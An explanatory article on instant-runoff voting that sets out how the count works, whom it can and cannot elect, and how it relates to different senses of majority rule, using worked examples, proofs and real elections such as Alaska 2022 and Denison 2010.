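# Can instant-runoff voting elect the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, and is that compatible with majority rule?

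## How an instant-runoff count works, and the short answer

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from ranked ballots. The count repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to its next choice. The candidate with the fewest first-place votes is therefore removed first and, barring a tie for last place, cannot win. IRV can, however, elect the candidate with the worst average ranking, or the one whom the most voters ranked last. It can also eliminate a candidate who would beat each of the others one on one, as happened in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) gives ballot totals showing that the Republican Nick Begich came last in first choices but would have beaten either opponent one on one. Whether such a result is compatible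 with majority rule depends on which majority is meant, because with three or more candidates there are several.

Americans usually call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting and the British the alternative vote. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way and India its president. In the United States, Alaska and Maine use it for statewide races, Hawaii uses it for some special elections, and three counties and 36 cities also use it, according to an MIT Election Lab explainer updated in June 2026. FairVote, which campaigns for the method, reports in *The 2026 elections and ranked choice voting* (2026) that Maine uses it for the state's primaries but, in November, only for congressional races. Alaskans voted in November 2026 to keep the system. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, reported 53.52 percent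 against repeal in the unofficial count of November 13, a far wider margin than the 743 votes by which repeal failed in 2024.

### The count, round by round

In the first round, each ballot counts for the candidate ranked first on it. A candidate with more than half of the votes wins. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won Alaska's governorship that way in November 2026, with 50.81 percent of first choices in the count that Percival reported. If no one has more than half, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. This repeats until someone has more than half of the ballots still counting. When only two candidates remain, one of them must have more than half unless they tie.

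In the Australian seat of Denison in 2010, the independent Andrew Wilkie won after starting third of five candidates. The Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined* gives the full count. Wilkie had 21.26 percent of first preferences, behind the Labor candidate on 35.79 percent and the Liberal on 22.65 percent. A minor candidate with 856 votes was eliminated first, followed by the Green, who by then had 12,572. Of the Green's ballots, 6,635 went to Wilkie and only 1,049 to the Liberal, which moved Wilkie into second place. The Liberal was eliminated next, most of those ballots also went to Wilkie, and he beat Labor by 33,217 votes to 31,642. A victory like this, by a candidate who did not lead on first-place votes, is called a come-from-behind win.

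A ballot transferred to a voter's third choice counts as much as a first-choice vote. Each ballot counts for one candidate at a time, so a voter's lower choices have no effect while the candidate above them survives. According to the voter guidance in the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information*, a second choice counts only if the first choice is eliminated. The count therefore never uses the preferences that supporters of the two finalists have among the other candidates.

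A ballot is exhausted once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated, and it plays no part in later rounds. A bullet vote, which ranks only one candidate, is exhausted as soon as that candidate is eliminated. In Maine and Alaska, certain marking errors, such as skipping two rankings in a row, can also exhaust a ballot. Australian federal elections avoid most of this because voters must rank every candidate for the House, as the Australian Electoral Commission's *Preferential voting* explains. Wilkie's 51.21 percent was therefore a share of all the valid votes.

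American statutes handle the missing ballots differently. Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, a candidate wins outright only with first rankings on more than half of all ballots cast for the office, including ballots with no first choice marked. Otherwise, candidates are eliminated until two remain, and the one with more votes wins, whatever share of the original ballots that is. Alaska's statute, in the text that FindLaw publishes, sets a slightly lower first-round threshold of half of the "active" ballots. The difference between ballots cast and ballots still counting has since been disputed in court.

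Both states break a tie for last place by lot. This creates the one exception to the short answer. If two candidates tie for the fewest first-place votes, only one is eliminated, and the other can in principle still win.

### An election with nineteen voters

*Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) illustrates the method with an election small enough to check by hand. Nineteen voters rank candidates A, B and C as follows.

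| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

There are 19 ballots, so a majority is ten. A has 6 first-place votes, B has 8 and C has 5. No candidate has a majority, so C is eliminated. C is the plurality loser, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes before any transfer. Four of C's ballots move to A and one moves to B, so A wins by 10 votes to 9.

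Is A a strong candidate? On most ways of reading the same nineteen ballots, A is the weakest of the three.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Borda score | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| First and second places combined | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| Last places | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The Borda score gives points by rank. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. A gets 12 points from six first places and 4 from four second places, for a total of 16. The candidate with the lowest total, here A, is the Borda loser. When every voter ranks all the candidates, the Borda loser is the candidate with the worst average ranking. A's average is about 2.16, against 2.05 for C and 1.79 for B. Bullet votes complicate the score because someone has to decide how many points an unranked candidate gets. McCune and Wilson try three conventions, giving each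 unranked candidate 1 point, half a point or none.

Bucklin voting, which several American cities used in the early twentieth century, adds second places to first places if no one has a majority of first places. The candidate with the lowest combined total is the Bucklin loser, which is again A, with 10. McCune and Wilson chose this measure partly as a stand-in for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they find acceptable, because few voters place a Bucklin loser in their top two.

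With complete ballots and no first-place majority, the Bucklin loser is also the candidate with the most last places. This can fail if a candidate has a first-place majority. Suppose ten of nineteen voters rank one candidate first and the other nine rank that candidate last, while the ten supporters split their last places evenly between the two rivals. The majority's favorite then has the most last places, nine against five for each rival, but any rule that respects first-place majorities will elect that candidate.

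Another way to judge candidates is to compare them two at a time, using every ballot. Ten voters rank A above B and nine rank B above A, so A wins that comparison. B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who wins the comparison with every rival, and a Condorcet loser is one who loses them all. This election has neither, because each candidate wins once and loses once. Theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

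These comparisons also explain A's poor Borda score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that a candidate's Borda score equals the total votes they would receive across all the two-way contests. A would receive 10 against B and 6 against C, for a score of 16. A beats B by one vote but loses to C by seven. IRV holds only the head-to-head contest between A and B, because C is eliminated first. The eight voters who ranked B first, C second and A last still have their ballots with B when the count ends, so their preference for C over A is never counted.

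C could beat A by more than two to one, but that does not make C the rightful winner, because B would beat C by an even wider margin. The example shows that "weakest" has more than one meaning. C is weakest on first places, A is weakest on every other line of the table, and IRV is designed to exclude only C.

McCune and Wilson also measure social utility, the sum of what all the voters gain from a candidate. To calculate it, they use spatial models, which are simulated elections where voters and candidates are points on a line or a plane and each voter ranks the candidates by distance. A candidate's utility to a voter is minus the distance between them, and the candidate's social utility is minus the total distance to all the voters. Social utility cannot be calculated from rankings alone because they do not record these distances. For example, a voter at 0 ranks a candidate at 1 ahead of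 a second candidate whether the second is at 2 or at 10, but the second candidate's utility to that voter is −2 in the first case and −10 in the other. Social utility can also disagree with the other measures, and McCune and Wilson note that even a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility in the field.

### Three meanings of "majority"

With two candidates, there is little dispute about majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, never makes a winner lose because of an added vote, and lets one changed vote break any tie. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, explains that a third option complicates this because there are then probably several majorities, made up of different people. Among the nineteen voters, two majorities favor different candidates. The six A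 voters and four of the C voters prefer A to B, while all the B voters and all the C voters prefer C to A.

The ambiguity has practical consequences. *Requiring Majority Winners for Congressional Elections* (Foley 2022) proposes that Congress require its members to win a majority but let each state choose the procedure, because the available procedures identify a majority winner in such different ways. Judging IRV requires distinguishing three senses of "majority".

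The strictest sense of "majority" is more than half of the first-place votes. No candidate in the nineteen-voter election has that many, since the leader, B, has 8. A candidate with more than half wins under IRV in the first round and would also beat every rival one on one, so the senses cannot conflict in that case.

A final-round majority is more than half of the ballots still counting when two candidates remain. A has one, with 10 of 19. Ballots that rank neither finalist are exhausted and no longer count, so a final-round majority can be less than half of all ballots cast. Suppose two of the four voters who ranked C, A, B had ranked only C. Their ballots would be exhausted when C was eliminated, and B would win instead of A, by 9 to 8. B would have 53 percent of the 17 ballots in the final round but 47 percent of the 19 cast.

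The remaining sense is a majority over each rival in turn, which a Condorcet winner has. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, argue that this is the sense that matters, and give an example in which IRV does not elect the Condorcet winner. Of the voters, 45 percent rank Red first, then Purple, then Blue; 25 percent rank Purple, Red, Blue; and 30 percent rank Blue, Purple, Red. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. But Purple has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and Red then beats Blue by 70 to 30, even though 55 percent of the voters prefer Purple to Red.

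This pattern is called the center squeeze. Rivals on both sides take first-place votes from a broadly acceptable candidate, who is then eliminated early. The preferences in Foley and Maskin's example are single-peaked, which means the candidates can be placed on a line, here Red, Purple, Blue, so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favorite in either direction. No voter in such an electorate ranks the middle candidate last. The nineteen voters' preferences are not single-peaked, because each of their three candidates is some voter's last choice.

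Ballots that leave candidates out shrink head-to-head majorities as well as final-round ones, so the objection about exhausted ballots does not apply to IRV alone. In the Alaska election, according to the totals in Hyman and colleagues, 87,859 voters ranked Begich above the Democrat Mary Peltola, who won, and 79,451 ranked Peltola above Begich. Another 21,272 expressed no preference between the two. Begich's majority over Peltola was therefore 46.6 percent of all ballots cast. Peltola won the final round against the Republican Sarah Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026, with 48.4 percent of all ballots cast.

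## Proofs: whom the count can never elect, and how few first-place votes a winner can have

Ties aside, the candidate with the fewest first-place votes cannot win, because the count eliminates that candidate first. If the count ends before any elimination, the winner has more than half of the first-place votes, and therefore more than all the others combined.

Some election offices stop the count at the first majority, some continue past it, and some remove several trailing candidates at once. These differences do not change the winner, provided that officials remove candidates together only when none of them could still catch up.

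### Stopping early and removing candidates together

Suppose a candidate holds more than half of the ballots still in the count. The rivals together hold fewer. When a rival is eliminated, that rival's ballots go to another rival, to the leader or out of the count, so the rivals' combined total never grows. The leader loses no ballots, so no rival can overtake.

Tenner and Warrington (2019), in *Accumulation Charts for Instant-Runoff Elections*, treat stopping the count at a majority as an optional step that may shorten the work but does not change the outcome. They prefer to run every round, because the full sequence shows where each candidate's voters ended up. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, points out that the extra rounds can also enlarge the winner's majority. A published winning percentage therefore depends partly on when officials stopped counting.

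Removing the lowest several candidates at once does not change the winner if their combined votes are fewer than those of the next candidate up. Even if one of them received all the group's votes, that candidate would still trail everyone outside the group. A count that removed one candidate at a time would therefore eliminate the whole group before anyone else. After that, each ballot counts for the voter's highest-ranked remaining candidate, regardless of the order in which the group was eliminated.

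New York City did this in its 2021 Democratic mayoral primary. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) reproduces the official table. At one point the four weakest remaining candidates had 7,819, 7,093, 4,060 and 2,780 votes. Their combined 21,752 votes were fewer than the 23,314 for Shaun Donovan, the next candidate up, and the city removed all four in one step. It later removed three more candidates, whose combined 115,590 votes were fewer than Andrew Yang's 121,597.

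Removing everyone except the top two is a different method from IRV and can elect a different winner. It would have removed Andrew Wilkie, who won the Australian seat of Denison from third place. In *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, Kondratev and Nesterov (2018) construct an election where five candidates have 22, 21, 20, 19 and 18 percent of first-place votes. Plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, elects the one with 22 percent. A runoff between the top two elects the one with 21 percent, and IRV elects the one with 20 percent.

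### Ties for last place

A tie for last place can break the guarantee, as an example with ten voters shows. Four of them rank A first, three rank B, C, A in that order, and three rank C, B, A. B and C tie for the fewest first-place votes, with three each. If officials draw lots to decide which of the two to eliminate, the loser's three ballots pass to the other, who beats A by 6 to 4, so a candidate who tied for last place wins whichever way the draw goes.

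Another possible rule eliminates both tied candidates together, so A wins. This is not one of the safe joint eliminations, because B and C have six votes combined and A has only four. A is the Condorcet loser, since six of the ten voters prefer B to A and six prefer C to A. McCune and Wilson note that some definitions of IRV may allow a Condorcet loser to win after a tie, but that breaking the tie at random prevents this.

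Australian election rules generally try to break ties by a countback first, according to Morton. Officials return to the most recent stage at which the tied candidates had different totals, and they draw lots only if no such stage exists. A tie at the first elimination has no earlier stage, so officials draw lots immediately.

*Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) reports that ties occur in real votes, and that finding every candidate who could win under some way of breaking them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every count with several ties. The exception matters little in large electorates, because the probability of a tie approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

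*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) proves that a candidate with no first-place votes cannot win, even when tied for last place. When another candidate with no votes is eliminated, no ballots move. Eventually only one candidate without votes remains, alone in last place, and is eliminated too.

### Condorcet losers and candidates whom a majority ranks last

If the count continues until two candidates remain, each ballot that ranks either of them counts for the one it ranks higher, so the final tally is their head-to-head comparison. The winner has therefore beaten at least one rival head to head. A Condorcet loser beats no one, so IRV cannot elect one.

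Incomplete ballots do not affect this proof, because a ballot that ranks neither finalist counts in neither the last round nor the head-to-head comparison.

The proof shows only that the winner would beat at least one opponent. A won the nineteen-voter election but would have lost to C head to head.

If every ballot is complete, instant-runoff voting also cannot elect a candidate X whom more than half of the voters rank last. Those voters prefer every rival to X, so X loses every head-to-head comparison. X is therefore a Condorcet loser and cannot win. Kondratev and Nesterov call this property the majority loser criterion.

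Plurality voting can elect a candidate whom a majority of voters rank last. Morton describes an election in which A has 45 percent of first-place votes, B has 30 percent and smaller candidates share the other 25 percent. Every voter who doesn't rank A first ranks A last. Plurality voting elects A, but under IRV the smaller candidates' ballots eventually transfer to B, who wins by 55 percent to 45.

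The protection begins only at a majority. A won the nineteen-voter election with nine last places, one short of a majority.

The condition that ballots be complete also matters if "last" includes candidates a voter leaves off the ballot. Suppose 40 voters rank only A, 35 rank only B and 25 rank only C. C is eliminated, those 25 ballots exhaust, and A beats B by 40 to 35. Sixty of the 100 voters left A off their ballots, but they did not agree on an alternative. A is also the Condorcet winner on these ballots.

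Kondratev and Nesterov also consider voters who reject several candidates at once. If more than half of the voters rank every member of some group above everyone outside it, IRV elects a member of the group, even if those voters disagree about which member is best. Their ballots count for members of the group until only one member is left. That member then has more than half of all the ballots and cannot be eliminated.

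This explains the result of the five-candidate election. The three candidates with the fewest first-place votes had 57 percent between them, and all of their voters ranked the two leaders last. Under IRV, if more than half of the voters rank a group of candidates above all the others, someone from that group always wins. By this test, IRV gives a majority more power than a top-two runoff or plurality voting. For a group of three in a field of five, a top-two runoff guarantees a win for the group only with more than 60 percent of the voters, and plurality voting only with more than 75 percent.

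### The smallest first-place share that can win

Instant-runoff voting can never elect the plurality loser, but this rules out only one candidate, however many run. If a newcomer enters the race and gets a single vote, the newcomer becomes the plurality loser, and the result no longer rules out the candidate who would otherwise have been last. That candidate may still be unable to win, because a candidate in second-last place must overtake someone to avoid being eliminated next, and can gain votes only from the plurality loser's ballots at that point.

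The candidate with the second-fewest first-place votes can win if enough ballots transfer to them from eliminated candidates. Suppose 1,000 voters choose among four candidates, and all of D's and B's ballots pass to W.

| Round | D | W | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 127 | 250 | 499 |
| 2 | out | 251 | 250 | 499 |
| 3 | out | 501 | out | 499 |

W starts with 12.7 percent of first-place votes and wins by two votes. This result depends on almost all of D's voters ranking W next. If two of them had ranked only D, W would have had 249 votes in the second round and been eliminated instead of B.

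W's total nearly doubles at each step, and no candidate's total can more than double. The eliminated candidate has no more votes than any survivor, so a survivor can gain at most as many votes as they already hold. With complete ballots and no ties, the winner has more than half of the votes when two candidates remain, so they must have had more than a quarter when three remained, more than an eighth when four remained, and so on. With *n* candidates at the start, the winner needs more than 1/2^(*n*−1) of the first-place votes.

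| Candidates | Minimum first-place share under IRV | Minimum under plurality voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10% |

A winner can have exactly the minimum share only if ties occur and are broken in the winner's favor. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, prove the limit by the same doubling argument and construct elections that reach it. With four candidates and eight voters, the first-place votes in their construction are 1, 1, 2 and 4. One of the candidates with a single vote ties for last in every round, survives each time and receives every transferred ballot. Without ties, W could have won the 1,000-voter election with 126 first-place votes if D had 125, but could not have won with 125.

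Pierczyński and Skowron studied how many voters find the winner acceptable. They assume each voter accepts at least their favorite, so a guaranteed share of first places is also a guaranteed share of voters who accept the winner. In their worst case, everyone accepts the candidate who drops out first, while only the voters who ranked the winner first accept the winner. On this measure, IRV's guarantee is weaker than plurality voting's whenever three or more candidates run. But plurality voting can elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last, and IRV cannot, at least when ballots are complete. Neither guarantee describes a typical result, and Wilkie, in a field of five, had more than three times the minimum.

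Exhausted ballots do not lower the limit, even though a winner then needs only a majority of the ballots still counting. If we add the winner's name to the bottom of every ballot that omits it, no first-place vote changes. Each altered ballot counts for the same candidates as before, then passes to the winner instead of leaving the count. In every round, the rivals' totals are the same and the winner's is the same or higher, so the candidates drop out in the same order and the same candidate wins. Every ballot now reaches the winner in the end, so the doubling argument applies and gives the same minimum.

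In practice, exhausted ballots make it harder for a candidate who starts far behind to win, because that candidate depends on transfers. If everyone in a three-candidate race ranks only one candidate, no votes transfer, and the candidate with the most first-place votes wins with more than a third of them.

### How far down the list the winner can be

Morton shows how to tell from the first-place votes alone which candidates could still win. He works upward from last place and marks each candidate who has more votes than everyone below combined. No one below the highest marked candidate can win, because all of them together could not overtake that candidate or anyone above. In W's election the highest marked candidate is W, with 127 votes against D's 124. B has 250, one fewer than W and D combined, so B is not marked and W can still win.

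If the candidate in second place has more first-place votes than all the candidates below combined, the top two must be the finalists, so only the second-place candidate can come from behind to win.

New York's 2021 primary shows how few candidates the first-place votes can rule out in a large field. With all write-ins counted as one candidate, there were 14 candidates and 942,031 first-place votes. In theory, a candidate could have won with as few as 115 of those votes. The write-ins came last with 1,568, and Isaac Wright Jr. was next with 2,242, or 0.24 percent. Morton's procedure marks only Wright, so the first-place votes ruled out only the write-ins.

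If every other voter had ranked Wright second, he would have overtaken his rivals one by one and beaten Eric Adams by 652,628 to 289,403. In the actual count, 12 of the write-in ballots transferred to Wright, and he was eliminated next. Morton calls an election "fully competitive" when first-place votes can rule out at most the last-place candidate, and says that such elections are fairly unlikely in practice. Even in such an election, a candidate near the bottom needs far more transfers than Wright received in order to win.

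### When the plurality loser wins both halves

IRV's guarantee about the plurality loser applies to an election as a whole. If officials split the ballots into two piles and counted each separately, the overall plurality loser could win both counts. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) studies elections in which a candidate wins each part but loses when the parts are combined. In one example, all of A's and B's voters rank C second. Of C's voters, 560 rank A second and 438 rank B second. The following split produces the paradox.

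| Ballots | A first | B first | C first | First out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part one | 400 | 599 | 499 | A | C beats B, 899 to 599 |
| Part two | 600 | 400 | 499 | B | C beats A, 899 to 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | C | A beats B, 1,560 to 1,437 |

C wins both parts because a different rival comes last in each. In the combined count C is last by one vote and drops out, although C would have beaten either rival one on one. McCune and Wilson prove that a candidate who wins both parts of a three-candidate race but loses the combined count must have at least 25 percent of first-place votes overall. By the doubling argument, winning a part requires at least a quarter of its first-place votes, so a candidate who wins both parts has at least a quarter of the total.

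The split in this example is artificial, and C's voters may have nothing in common beyond their rankings. But the paradox means that officials in any IRV count cannot find the winner by counting each precinct separately and comparing the results. They need the total number of ballots with each ranking across the whole electorate.

### Why counts for several seats are different

The single transferable vote (STV) extends IRV to elections for several seats. Australia uses it for the Senate and Scotland for local councils. Under STV, a candidate with the fewest first-place votes can win a seat even if no tie occurs.

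Under STV, candidates win seats by reaching a quota. The usual quota is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. With 100 voters and two seats it is 34, the smallest whole number that two candidates can reach but three cannot. If a candidate passes the quota, STV transfers the surplus to the voters' next choices before eliminating anyone. IRV has no such step, because the count ends when someone wins the only seat.

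Suppose A has 60 first-place votes, B has 25, C has 14 and D has 1. All of A's and C's voters rank D second.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 60 | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| After A's surplus moves | 34, wins a seat | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| After C drops out | 34 | 25 | out | 41, wins a seat |

A has 26 votes more than the quota. Under the method common in Australia, all 60 of A's ballots move to D, each at 26/60 of its original value, so they add 26 votes. This moves D from last place to second before the first elimination, and C is eliminated instead. D could have started with no first-place votes if C had started with 15. In a single-seat count of the same ballots, A would have won immediately with 60 votes.

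*A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (McCune, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which instant-runoff voting (IRV) and single transferable vote (STV) treat the bottom two candidates in opposite ways. Among 10,000 voters, five candidates have 4,998, 1,252, 1,251, 1,250 and 1,249 first places. When IRV fills a single seat, the candidate with 1,249 is eliminated first. The candidate with 1,250 eventually receives all the ballots of the other three trailing candidates and beats the leader by 5,002 to 4,998. When STV fills four seats, the quota is 2,001, so the leader has a surplus of 2,997. The leader's voters split their second choices equally among the candidates with 1,252, 1,251 and 1,249, so each of these gains 999 votes and passes the quota. The plurality loser therefore wins a seat, and the IRV winner is the only candidate without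 one.

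## Proofs: how the candidate with the fewest first-place votes can be the majority's choice

IRV always starts by eliminating the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, even though that candidate may be able to beat every rival one on one. For example, 100 voters might choose among three candidates, with L on the left, C in the center and R on the right.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
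|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | L | C | R |
| 38 | R | C | L |
| 16 | C | L | R |
| 10 | C | R | L |

R has 38 first-place votes, L has 36 and C has 26. Nobody has a majority, so C drops out. Sixteen of C's ballots pass to L and ten to R, and L wins 52 to 48.

Against L alone, C would have won 64 to 36, with the support of C's own 26 voters and all 38 of R's. Against R alone, C would have won 62 to 38, with the same 26 voters and all 36 of L's. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and no voter ranks C last. Of the three head-to-head majorities, 64, 62 and 52, the instant-runoff count uses only the smallest. This pattern is called the center squeeze, and it also occurred in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and in Alaska in 2022.

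Suppose all 74 of L's and R's voters had ranked C last. C would then have lost to each rival by 74 to 26, but the totals would still have been 38, 36 and 26 in the first round and 52 to 48 in the second. The count never uses the lower choices of L's and R's voters, so identifying a center squeeze requires the full rankings, or some other knowledge of how the finalists' supporters ranked C, in addition to the round-by-round totals.

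### The examples of Borda and Condorcet

Two eighteenth-century French mathematicians published examples of such elections, both as objections to plurality voting. Barnett's *The French Connection* (2020) translates the passages. In Jean-Charles de Borda's 1784 paper, 21 voters cast 8 first-place votes for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. C would beat each rival head-to-head by 13 to 8. Borda observed that C was "really the first" despite having fewer votes than either rival, but he based this judgment on points and did not mention that C wins both comparisons.

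The Marquis de Condorcet compared the candidates in pairs in his *Essai* of 1785. In his example, 23 of 60 voters rank A first, 19 rank B first and 18 rank C first. All of A's and B's voters rank C second, so C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19. In Barnett's translation, Condorcet concludes that the candidate whom the majority really prefers "would have the least numbers of votes" under the ordinary method.

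Plurality voting elects A in both examples, although A loses to each of the others one on one. IRV does better because it elects B, who beats A by 13 to 8 on Borda's ballots and by 35 to 25 on Condorcet's. But it first eliminates C, the majority's choice in both examples.

It is harder to establish whether Condorcet extended the objection to successive elimination. Nanson, in *Methods of election*, a paper read in 1882, reports that Condorcet mentioned the method "only to be condemned", citing an 1804 edition of Condorcet's works. IRV was then known as Ware's method, after W. R. Ware of Harvard, who appears to have been the first to propose it for actual use.

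Nanson's criticism, under the heading *Wake's Method* (a misprint for Ware's), is that IRV can never elect the worst candidate in the majority's order but may elect the next worst. The example of 100 voters also illustrates this if C is replaced by three similar center candidates who share the 26 first-place votes, and every voter ranks the three together where C used to be. Each of them would beat L by 64 to 36 and R by 62 to 38. None can collect more than 26 votes, so all three are eliminated and L still wins, despite losing head-to-head to three of the four other candidates.

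### Three candidates: the majority's choice loses only from last place

With three candidates and no ties, IRV rejects a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate is the plurality loser.

Suppose first that the Condorcet winner, C, has the fewest first-place votes. No rival can have more than half of the first-place votes, because that rival would then beat C one on one. So C is eliminated, and the count goes to a second round.

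Now suppose C does not have the fewest first-place votes. If C has a majority, C wins immediately. Otherwise, one rival is eliminated and C faces the other in the final round. That round is their head-to-head comparison, which C wins by definition. Both halves of the proof hold even if some ballots are incomplete.

In a three-way race, then, a Condorcet winner who places at least second in first-choice votes wins under instant-runoff voting. If six of L's voters in the 100-voter election had ranked C first and L second, L would have been eliminated with 30 votes to C's 32, and C would have beaten R by 62 to 38.

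In a three-candidate race, a candidate with more than a third of the first-place votes cannot be last, so a Condorcet winner with that many always wins. Morton proves the same for any number of candidates, even if the Condorcet winner passes one third only through transfers. While three or more candidates remain, at least one has a third of the votes or less and is therefore behind the Condorcet winner, who reaches the final round and wins it.

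### Four or more candidates

With more candidates, a Condorcet winner who has the fewest first-place votes still loses. A Condorcet winner who isn't last in first-place votes can also lose, because transferred votes may put other candidates ahead of them.

Suppose a fourth candidate, M, enters the 100-voter election and takes 17 of L's 36 first-place votes. M's 17 voters rank L second, L's remaining 19 voters rank M second, and everyone else ranks M just below L.

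| Round | R | C | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 26 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 | 38 | 26 | 36 | out |
| 3 | 48 | out | 52 | out |

C would still beat every rival one on one and now starts in second place. But M's ballots all go to L, which leaves C last in the second round.

With five candidates, the Condorcet winner can lose even after leading the first count. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote*, spread voters evenly along a line from 0 to 100 and put candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. Each voter ranks the candidates by distance. The first-place shares are 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5 and 19 percent, so the candidate at 50, the Condorcet winner, leads and would win under plurality voting. When the two outer candidates are eliminated, their votes go to the candidates at 29 and 71, who rise to 39.5 percent each. The candidate at 50 still has 21 percent and is eliminated next.

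Grofman and Feld prove that this reversal cannot happen with four or fewer candidates if preferences are single-peaked. With four candidates on a line, a Condorcet winner without a first-place majority must be one of the two in the middle. Whichever rival drops out first, at most one of the other two rivals gains votes. If the Condorcet winner led at the start, a rival who gains no votes is still behind, so the Condorcet winner reaches the final round.

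### How few first-place votes the majority's choice can have

With three candidates, a Condorcet winner's share of first-place votes can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose 500 voters rank L, C, R, another 500 rank R, C, L, and a single voter ranks C first. C beats each rival by 501 to 500 but has only one of the 1,001 first-place votes. Making both blocs equally larger shrinks C's share further. The share cannot reach zero, because L and R would then have all the first-place votes. Either one of them would have a majority and beat C, or each would have half and C could at best tie with both.

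With four candidates, the majority's choice can have no first-place votes at all. Suppose 34 voters rank A first, 33 rank B first, 33 rank D first, and all 100 rank C second. Head to head, C beats A by 66 to 34 and beats both B and D by 67 to 33.

Morton gives a less even version, in which 40 voters rank A, C, B, D, 35 rank B, C, D, A, and 25 rank D, C, B, A. C is again the Condorcet winner. IRV eliminates C and then D, and B beats A by 60 to 40. Whether C is the Condorcet winner depends on how D's voters rank B and C. If 16 of those 25 had ranked B above C, B would have beaten C by 51 to 49 and become the Condorcet winner, with every total in the IRV count unchanged.

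Extreme cases like these require almost everyone to agree on a second choice. If the two flanks are equal in size, every ballot is complete, and C has a share *c* of the first-place votes, C beats both rivals only if more than (1 − 2*c*)/(1 − *c*) of each flank's voters rank C second.

| C's first-place share | Each flank's share | Flank voters who must rank C second |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | more than 50% |
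| 25% | 37.5% | more than 66.7% |
| 20% | 40% | more than 75% |
| 10% | 45% | more than 88.9% |
| 1% | 49.5% | more than 99.0% |

A three-way center squeeze therefore requires the candidates on either side to each have more first-place votes than the center candidate, but less than a majority. The center candidate then has less than a third of the first-place votes, and needs enough second choices from both sides to beat each rival head-to-head. In the 100-voter election, C needs second place from at least 25 of R's 38 voters to beat L, and from at least 25 of L's 36 to beat R.

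These numbers change if some voters cast bullet votes, ranking only one candidate. A supporter of R who ranks only R adds a vote to neither side in the comparison between C and L. If the flank voters who did not rank C second had all cast bullet votes, C would have needed second-place rankings from only 11 of R's voters and 13 of L's to win both comparisons. If every flank voter had cast a bullet vote, C would have lost both.

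*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 480 voters, of whom 50 rank only one candidate and another 60 rank C last. A has 180 first-place votes, B has 170 and C has 130. IRV eliminates C, and B then beats A by 240 to 230. But C is the Condorcet winner, and on the same ballots would have beaten A by 250 to 220 and B by 260 to 190. B is also the Borda loser, with 430 points to A's 450 and C's 510 if unranked candidates get none.

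### Candidates on a line and the median voter

The preferences of the 100 voters are single-peaked on the line L, C, R. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and single-peakedness excludes the two that put the middle candidate last. It excludes a larger share of the rankings when there are more candidates. With *k* candidates it allows 2^(*k*−1) rankings, or 16 of the 120 for five candidates.

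The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out Condorcet cycles. Ties aside, there is always a Condorcet winner, and it is the median voter's favorite. Foley and Maskin give a short proof, which the 100 voters can illustrate. If the voters stand in order of their favorites, with L's 36 on the left, then C's 26, then R's 38, the two in the middle, numbers 50 and 51, both favor C. Because preferences are single-peaked, the 62 voters whose favorite is L or C prefer C to R, and the 64 whose favorite is C or R prefer C to L. In any single-peaked electorate, more than half of the voters likewise prefer the median voter's favorite to any rival on either side.

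If preferences are known to be single-peaked, first-place totals can be enough to identify a center squeeze. In a three-candidate race, the middle candidate is the Condorcet winner if neither of the other two has a majority of first-place votes. If the middle candidate also has the fewest first-place votes, they lose under IRV. Foley and Maskin do not expect real ballots to fit a line perfectly, and in Alaska's August 2022 election about 4.5 percent of ballots did not.

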